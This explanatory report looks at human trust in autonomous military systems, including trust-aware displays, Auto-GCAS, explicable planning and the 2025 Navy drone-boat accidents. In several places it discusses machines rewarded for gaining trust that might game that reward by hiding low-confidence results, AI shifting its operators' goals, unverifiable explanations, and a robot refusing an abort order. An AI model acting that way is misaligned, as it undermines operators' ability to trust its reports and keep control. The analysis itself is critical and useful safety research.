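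The researchers tested this software on 100 people in one experiment and 97 in another. Among the fixed displays, the most transparent produced the best decisions but slower responses. The adaptive displays fell between the highest and lowest fixed levels on both measures, and none beat the best fixed display on either. One adaptive version led to better decisions than the middle fixed level but took longer. Designers could therefore choose how much speed to give up for accuracy. The researchers did not test a display that switched levels at random, which might also have fallen in between. Their model also came entirely from people using fixed displays, so it did not account for any effect of switching.

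Other studies report larger benefits. *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (Pang and Liu, 2020) tested a simulated swarm that adjusted its movements using a model of human trust. In a study with 50 volunteers, trust scores rose and so did task performance, which is the more useful result. Nam and colleagues reduced the error in predicting trust by up to 39.6 per cent compared with an existing model, though better predictions do not by themselves improve a mission. *When To Seek Help* (2024) uses trust estimates to decide when a robot should ask its human supervisor for help.

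### Whether an intervention shows distrust

Webb and Hunt list more frequent manual overrides, closer monitoring, less delegation and expressions of frustration as signs that trust is falling. An override alone is weak evidence of this. In the study by Williams and colleagues, changing the radius was part of the job, so a participant might reduce it to confirm a survivor while trusting the swarm completely. Yuh and Jain found that reliance varied with the combination of trust and self-confidence, so a confident pilot may take over from an aircraft when a less confident pilot with the same trust in it would not.

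The Purdue model treats disagreement as much stronger evidence of low trust. It assumes that people with high trust follow the advice 98 per cent of the time, that people with low trust reject it more than 99 per cent of the time, and that a person initially has a 13 per cent chance of having low trust. If these rates are applied directly to that starting figure, a single disagreement raises the chance to about 87 per cent. If operators instead intervened in 40 per cent of tasks when their trust was low and 20 per cent when it was high, because they often had other reasons to intervene, one intervention would raise the chance only from 13 to 23 per cent.

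Agreement with the robot can also be misleading, as in the armour task. Gunmen were in half the buildings. Given the robot's accuracy, when it recommended light armour, following the advice took nine seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour took seven. A cautious person who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armour would therefore have done well. The model would have counted this person's choices as high trust whenever the robot recommended heavy armour and low trust whenever it recommended light.

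Such mistakes could disrupt a real mission. If the operator cancelled a descent because of an ambulance, software that mistook this for distrust might respond with a long explanation of why the descent was safe, just when the operator was busy. A better design would let the operator press one key to give a reason, such as "new information", "wrong identification" or "my preference". Engineers could also use these answers for retraining, since only "wrong identification" indicates a recognition error by the software.

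### Whether a machine should manage its user's trust

A machine already influences trust whenever it gives a warning, and few people would object to a warning that lowers trust when smoke has made the cameras unreliable. Webb and Hunt propose such "trust dampening" as well as ways of rebuilding trust. An adaptive display could also help by giving a complacent operator more evidence to check and a busy operator less to read.

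The case for managing trust is weaker when the machine cannot estimate its own reliability. Software that cannot recognise vehicles under snow may try to correct an operator's well-founded doubts. An accurate estimate of the operator's trust would not help, because the machine's estimate of its own reliability would be wrong.

The goal designers give the machine also matters. In an earlier Purdue paper, *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, Akash, Reid and Jain (2019) concluded that raising trust is not always beneficial and that the controller should aim to improve task performance. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), a study of a simulated reconnaissance mission, instead proposes an additional reward for gaining a person's trust in the short term, to bring larger benefits later. This could help when a good machine starts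 with a sceptical user. But if the reward were too large, search software might earn more reward by choosing easy valleys or leaving out low-confidence results than by finding launchers.

Attempts to repair trust carry a similar risk. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) examines how apologies with promises, explanations and denials affect people's trust after a robot fails to deliver medicine properly. Webb and Hunt report that no repair method has proved best overall. An apology is useful to a soldier only if it comes with information about when the failure might happen again. Otherwise, it may restore trust in a machine that is just as likely to fail.

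Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Calibration compares trust with a stable standard of trustworthiness, but AI may change its user's beliefs or goals, and so change the standard. If the aircraft's reports kept emphasising how much ground they had covered, the operator might come to judge them by speed and care less about hidden launchers. The operator's trust would then match how well the aircraft performed on the wrong goal. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and parts of a military mission are well defined, such as whether the aircraft fly over the village. It is harder to settle in advance whether a descent is worth the risk of alerting people on the ground, and the aircraft should not be able to change the answer by changing what the operator values.

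Designers can often avoid managing trust by changing what the machine is allowed to do. Webb and Hunt point out that a task requires less trust when a person takes more control. If an operator doubts the aircraft's judgement near civilians, designers can require it to get approval before each descent instead of trying to persuade the operator to trust it. This takes time and attention, so it won't suit every mission, but the operator can remain doubtful while gathering evidence.

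It would be reasonable to let machines adjust how much accurate information they show and when, and suggest a lower autonomy level, but not to reward them for being trusted. Operators should also be able to see when the display has changed and lock it at one level, so that they don't assume all is well when a warning has been hidden.

### Learning in the field and earlier tests

Whether earlier test results still apply after feedback depends on what the feedback changes. Telling the aircraft that an object is a tractor does not change the software, so the results still apply if the tests covered this kind of input. A new permission also leaves the software unchanged, but it may put the aircraft in a situation nobody has tested. An aircraft that always asked for approval during testing may behave differently when it can descend at once. Retraining creates a new version of the software, so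 earlier results are evidence about a related system rather than the one now flying.

Operators may misjudge the new version even if it is better overall. Suppose that after retraining, the aircraft find 85 per cent of launchers on open ground, down from 90, and 70 per cent under trees, up from 50. If half the launchers are in each type of terrain, the overall rate rises from 70 to 77.5 per cent. An operator whose trust was perfectly calibrated to the old version now trusts the aircraft five percentage points too much in the open and 20 too little under trees.

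To show with 95 per cent confidence that the aircraft stray over the village in fewer than 5 per cent of missions, testers need 59 missions in a row without a violation, under conditions like those of real use. A retrained version needs another 59 unless engineers can show that the change could not affect navigation. Weekly retraining could therefore produce new versions faster than anyone could test them. For weapons, the retesting rules in Directive 3000.09 would also apply.

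Armed forces can still learn from missions without letting the aircraft rewrite their own software in flight. Engineers could collect corrections, retrain the software on the ground and run the new version in shadow mode while the old version flies. This would show many differences in what the two versions recognise. It could not fully test how the new version flies, because the pictures would come from routes the old version chose.

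## Expected behaviour: when the system does what its users predicted

An operator who has flown the search aircraft for months can usually predict what they will do next, at least until engineers retrain the software. Researchers could measure how often these predictions are correct by pausing a simulated mission at 20 points and asking the operator what one of the aircraft will do next. An operator who got 16 answers right would score 80 per cent.

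The figure depends on how much detail the researchers ask for. An operator may know that an aircraft will inspect a warm object but not which side it will approach from. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, point out that as robots gain autonomy, people can tell them what to do rather than how to do it, and that this can lead to unexpected behaviour. If an operator orders the aircraft to find the launcher by noon without specifying a route, some of its movements will probably be unexpected.

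It also matters whose predictions researchers count. Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that a weapon will work as anticipated, but the testers may not expect the same behaviour as the soldiers who later stand next to it.

### Where expectations come from

| Source | What the operator expects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The aircraft turn back at 25 per cent battery, the figure in the manual | An update may have changed the figure |
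| Training | They recognise vehicles well, as they did in exercises | The exercises took place in summer |
| Doctrine | They approach from behind high ground, as the unit's pilots do | The software may prefer the shortest route |
| Past missions | They ignore farm buildings, as they always have | Nobody had parked a launcher beside one before |
| Comparison with human comrades | They report anything strange, as a good scout would | The software reports only the kinds of object it can recognise |

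People tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust when it makes an error, according to research summarised in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). They are more forgiving of errors by other people. Training that shows operators where a machine fails could therefore protect their trust later, because those failures would no longer surprise them.

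A slide heading by Jackson and colleagues at Draper Laboratory, an American engineering organisation, links mismatched expectations to a lack of trust, citing Lee and See's 2004 paper rather than new data. Their own project combined a literature review with a study of operators. It covered four systems: the Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter, the X-47B experimental jet, the Tigershark drone and parachute loads that steer themselves.

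This work led to rules of thumb for judging a design, including that operators should have access to the system's rationale. One example contrasts a planning display that hides the constraints on a route with one that shows terrain and lines of sight. An operator who can see that a hill would block the radio link will expect the aircraft to fly around it.

Evaluators then score each problem by how often it occurs, how much it matters and how persistent it is. In the sample scoring grids, a problem with the greatest impact scores 3 or 4 if it occurs many times an hour, but only 1 or 2 if it occurs less than once per mission. This scoring suits everyday irritations but would underrate a rare surprise that could kill someone. The slides don't give the number of operators or any trust measurements, and they list validating the rules as a next step. They offer a plausible way to find mismatches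 but little evidence of how mismatches affect trust.

### Unexpected behaviour and wrong behaviour

The claim that mismatches reduce trust is also too broad, because a system can surprise its users by doing better than they predicted.

| | Good for the mission | Bad for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A drone wingman turns away from a missile, as its pilot has seen it do in training | A mine detector misses plastic mines, as its crew knows it will |
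| Unexpected | A search aircraft leaves the direct route and flies behind a ridge to avoid an enemy radar, arriving four minutes late but unseen | A drone boat under tow starts its engine and capsizes the towboat |

The aircraft behind the ridge follows a better route than the one its operator expected. For those four minutes, however, the operator may see only that it has left the expected route, as it might with a navigation fault. Ordering it back would put it in view of the radar.

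Reliability is how often a system succeeds, while predictability is how well its users can tell beforehand when it will. Suppose that two mine detectors are tested on five fields containing 20 mines each, and that the mines are plastic in one field and metal in the other four. Detector A finds every metal mine and no plastic ones. Detector B finds 80 per cent of each kind. Both miss 20 of the 100 mines, so they are equally reliable.

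Now suppose engineers have time to probe one field by hand, and probing finds 90 per cent of the mines the detector missed there. A crew that knows detector A's weakness, and which field holds the plastic mines, will probe that field and leave only two mines in the ground. Detector B misses about four mines in every field, so probing one leaves about 16 across the five fields. The predictable detector is much safer, but only if its crew knows how it fails, because a crew that expected detector A to find everything would leave all 20 missed mines in the ground.

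### How much one surprise should change trust

Suppose that an operator is 95 per cent sure that the aircraft's software is sound. Sound software would surprise the operator on 10 per cent of missions, and faulty software on 80 per cent. Of 1,000 operators in this position, 950 have sound software, and 95 of them see a surprise on the next mission. Another 50 have faulty software, and 40 of them see a surprise. So the chance that the software is sound after one surprise is:

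95 ÷ (95 + 40) = about 70 per cent

The same calculation shows what should happen on later missions:

| What the operator has seen | Belief that the software is sound |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 95% |
| One surprise | 70% |
| Two surprises | 23% |
| One surprise, then one ordinary mission | 91% |
| One surprise, then two ordinary missions | 98% |

One surprise justifies a substantial loss of confidence, but two ordinary missions should more than restore it. An operator who stops using the aircraft after the first surprise will never see those missions. Even sound software has a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one surprise in ten missions, so such an operator would probably abandon it within ten.

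The calculation treats each mission as separate evidence about the same fault, but two ordinary summer missions would reveal little about a fault that appears only in snow. A belief of 70 per cent may also still be too low to justify flying. If faulty software could send an aircraft over the village, a commander could reasonably ground all four until engineers had found the cause.

### Explaining a surprise

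In *Explanations and trust*, Lyons, Hamdan and Vo (2023) examined how a robot can explain itself after doing something its human partner did not expect, using an urban search-and-rescue scenario. Research on repairing trust concentrates on apologies, but they point out that an apology may not suit unexpected behaviour, because the behaviour may not be an error. An explanation might instead prevent an unnecessary loss of trust.

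Suppose the aircraft surprised the operator by turning sharply, and it reports that it was avoiding a power line. The operator finds the line on a map. Sound software would probably turn there too, say 80 per cent of the time, as often as faulty software would. The turn is then no longer evidence of a fault, and the operator's belief that the software is sound should return to 95 per cent.

If the operator has no map to check, the explanation's effect on trust should depend on how often faulty software would give an equally plausible one. Suppose that sound software gives a plausible explanation after 90 per cent of its surprising actions. If faulty software does so after only 10 per cent, the operator's belief that the software is sound should rise from 70 to about 95 per cent. If faulty software also does so after 90 per cent, the belief should stay at 70 per cent. When software can produce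 a fluent reason for anything it does, its explanations should not restore a user's trust unless the user can check them.

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) found that some explanations without context can give people misplaced confidence. In their online study, participants watched short videos of robots failing to complete an inspection task, with explanations worded differently. Adding the history of what had happened increased trust and confidence and helped participants keep an accurate understanding of the robot, but only when the explanation also included context. The participants did not have to rely on the robots, so they risked nothing by trusting them, but a soldier with little time might be at least as easy to mislead.

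Refusals are harder to explain than other surprises. *When Robots Say No* (2025) discusses a robot that declines a new command because it is urgently helping a bystander. It treats the refusal as a threat to the user's belief in the robot's integrity, meaning its commitment to the team's goals, whereas a breakdown threatens belief in its ability. Good reasons may not be enough for a military operator, who needs to know beforehand which commands the machine can refuse. A well-briefed operator expects an aircraft to decline to fly over the village if its orders forbid it. But if the aircraft declined an order to abort a descent, the operator could no longer rely on the override, however good the explanation.

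### Auto-GCAS: a system that takes control from the pilot

Some of the best evidence from people whose lives depend on a machine concerns the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. It is meant for pilots who have become disoriented or passed out under high acceleration. Earlier systems mostly gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on.

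Engineers had begun developing Auto-GCAS by 1983. The slides *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describe "fierce resistance" from pilots, despite the lives it might save. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that pilots worried most about interference. An unexpected pull-up in combat could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft to enemy fire.

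The designers of Auto-GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, ranked three principles in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. One reason to put avoiding collisions last is that pilots can switch the system off, and then it prevents none. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single mistake by the system would probably make pilots switch it off.

Needless activations are a serious problem because real emergencies are so rare that even a low error rate can make most activations mistakes. Suppose that one flight in 100,000 is heading for the ground and that the system pulls up needlessly on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would experience about 100 needless pull-ups for every real rescue.

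To avoid this, the designers measured when pilots would expect to pull up themselves. Test pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The designers used the results to calculate a "nuisance budget", which is the time between the earliest point at which an automatic pull-up would not annoy pilots and the last point at which a pull-up at maximum performance would clear the ground. If pilots in some type of dive would accept a pull-up 1.5 seconds before that last point, the system has 1.5 seconds in which to act.

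The manoeuvre was also familiar, since it is consistent with how pilots train. Auto-GCAS levels the wings and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as activation nears, so the pilot can anticipate it.

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for 20 to 60 minutes each. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its performance in tests, the arrows and the familiar manoeuvre also helped. The test pilots accepted the system much more readily once the designers had dealt with pilots' worries about interference.

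These interviews are useful because the pilots had flown the real system at real risk. But no group flew it without the arrows or with an unfamiliar manoeuvre, so the study cannot show how much the arrows or the familiar manoeuvre added to trust. Test pilots also see the system activate repeatedly and know its engineers, whereas a pilot in an ordinary squadron may never see it activate. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied how the culture and organisation around these test pilots, as well as the system's capabilities, affected their trust.

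Researchers therefore studied Auto-GCAS in service. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a field study. The interviews covered how pilots' opinions had developed, how well pilots understood the system, and what part stories and reputation played. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* lists bases in Alaska, Italy and South Korea among those in the study. In a separate online survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, trust was related to the pilots' characteristics, their experience of the system and their situation. Pilots' use of the system was strongly related to how useful they thought it was. This survey cannot show whether pilots used the system because they thought it was useful or came to value it after they had started using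 it.

The system's first credited rescue of an F-16 took place over Syria, and *Fruits of Labor* in Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an early count of four pilots saved. A rescue is persuasive evidence that the system can work, even to pilots who only heard about it from a colleague. But the count leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and unnecessary activations, so pilots cannot use it to judge how much to trust the system.

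Lyons and colleagues also worried about too much trust. Pilots who believed that Auto-GCAS would always save them might fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrows to judge how close to the ground they could go. The designers intended the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. If it did so even when pilots flew more aggressively, they would have to get into such danger 50 times as often to cancel the benefit. That rate might not hold, though, because past accidents mostly did not involve pilots who were relying on a computer to pull them up.

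### Explicable planning

The Auto-GCAS designers built one familiar manoeuvre into the system. A machine that makes its own plans could instead predict what people expect and choose a plan close to that, even if another plan would be more efficient. Computer scientists call this explicable planning.

In *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of those actions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds the user's mental model, which consists of the user's beliefs about what the machine can do and the cost of each action. The expected plans are those that would have the lowest cost if these beliefs were correct. A plan's *inexplicability score* is its distance from the nearest expected plan, measured, for example, by the number of actions that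 differ.

One way to balance efficiency and expectation is to choose the plan with the lowest total:

total = cost + weight × inexplicability score

Suppose a search aircraft can take three routes to the wood. Each route has a flying time in minutes and a score, which is the number of legs that differ from the route the operator expects.

| Route | Minutes | Unexpected legs | Total, weight 0 | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 4 |
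|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the ridge | 10 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Partly along the road | 11 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Along the road | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

With a weight of 0, the operator's expectations don't affect the route, and the aircraft flies behind the ridge. With a weight of 1, it takes a route that is one minute longer but removes three of the four surprises. With a weight of 4, it takes a route that is four minutes longer than the ten-minute route but removes all four. Designers have to choose the weight, and the right choice depends on how the operator would respond to a surprise. If the operator would recall the aircraft when it disappeared behind the ridge, the ten-minute route might take the longest.

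Finding such a plan is hard because each added action can raise or lower the score. For example, a plan that begins with the aircraft flying away from the wood looks wrong until the rest is known, which may be an ordinary climb followed by a turn back. Software that discarded plans with odd beginnings would miss it.

A greater difficulty is finding out what the user expects. The method assumes that the machine already has an accurate copy of the user's mental model. Operators on different shifts may have different expectations, and the convoy's soldiers may have none. Expectations may also be mistaken. If the operator wrongly believes that the aircraft cannot fly safely behind the ridge, an aircraft that always takes the road will never correct that belief. The operator would predict the route correctly, but the mission would take longer than necessary. Explaining the better route before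 take-off would change the operator's expectation, so the aircraft could take that route and still do what the operator predicted.

In war, the most serious objection to predictable aircraft is that an enemy may be able to predict them too. Suppose four routes are equally good and the enemy has one missile team. If the aircraft always take the route their operator expects and the enemy learns which it is, every flight will meet the missiles, whereas only one in four will if the aircraft choose at random.

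The objection that predictability also helps the enemy is strongest when both sides base their predictions on the same evidence, such as past flights, but armed forces can give their own people more information. Before take-off, the software could choose a random route and show it to the operator, who would then expect it even if the radio link failed later. Designers can also make the aircraft's limits predictable while letting its other behaviour vary. For example, it might always avoid a certain village and never descend without approval, but take a different route each day. An enemy who discovered these limits could still exploit them, for example by hiding a launcher beside the village. Other friendly units would also need to know the route, because a missile battery may mistake an aircraft in an unexpected place for an enemy.

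### Drone-boat accidents in US Navy tests

In 2025, US Navy drone boats behaved unexpectedly in at least three tests. When the Navy tried to launch 30 boats in May, some rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats went idle. Towing them to shore took crews until nine the next morning.

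The boats used Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril. When they stopped, they became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, though stopping may be a sensible response to a bad input for a boat on its own. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. Anduril wrote "We do fail … a lot" in response to this and other reports.

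On 23 June a drone boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of a California harbour, throwing the captain into the water. The Navy told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the drone's engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The drone was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC, running software from the defence contractor L3Harris. Its engine was supposed to be in neutral and its autonomy mode off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that unlocked autonomy mode, which then came on. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object. It sped away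 while still tied to the towboat, crossed back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it.

An engineer who knew about the 80-metre rule might have predicted the first part of the incident, because a boat on a rope shorter than 80 metres could not obey the rule however hard it pulled. The towboat's captain had no reason to expect it, because the drone was supposed to be under tow with its autonomy off. The captain also had no way to take control of the drone. The rule does not explain why the drone then turned back and advanced quickly towards the towboat. The captain of another towboat steered between the drone and the captain in the water, and a third boat completed the rescue. The incident lasted about three minutes.

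The boats later received a physical button to block accidental commands, which makes this failure less likely. They also received a prominent display of their current mode, which addresses the mismatch itself by showing people nearby which behaviour to expect. Neither would let a towboat captain stop a drone that had already started to move.

In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. Reuters reported on 20 August 2025 that while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat was made by BlackSea Technologies, which makes the GARC, and the other by its rival Saronic. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the June and July accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between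 the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it fits Manson's description of the June accident, in which a mistaken message alone does not explain everything the boat did.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million. Reuters also reported that the Navy office that buys drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, on 27 May, before the June and July accidents. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Relieves PEO for Unmanned and Small Combatants* (2025) attributes the dismissal to a loss of confidence after investigators substantiated a complaint.

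The accidents also do not seem to be the main reason for the larger changes that followed. In late 2025 the Navy moved about 200 uncrewed projects from 25 offices into one organisation. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* links this move to an audit that a congressional watchdog finished in classified form in March 2025, before any of the three incidents. The auditors blamed leadership turnover, scattered programmes and rigid requirements. The Navy reorganised the work again in August 2026, and the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) also gives fragmented management as the reason.

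By then the boats were doing more demanding work. Novelly (2026), in *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*, reported that a Saronic boat had rescued the crew. In Manson's account of the 2025 tests, the drone programme's leaders were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. But Barrett (2026), in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, reported that the Navy confirmed the exercise in July 2026.
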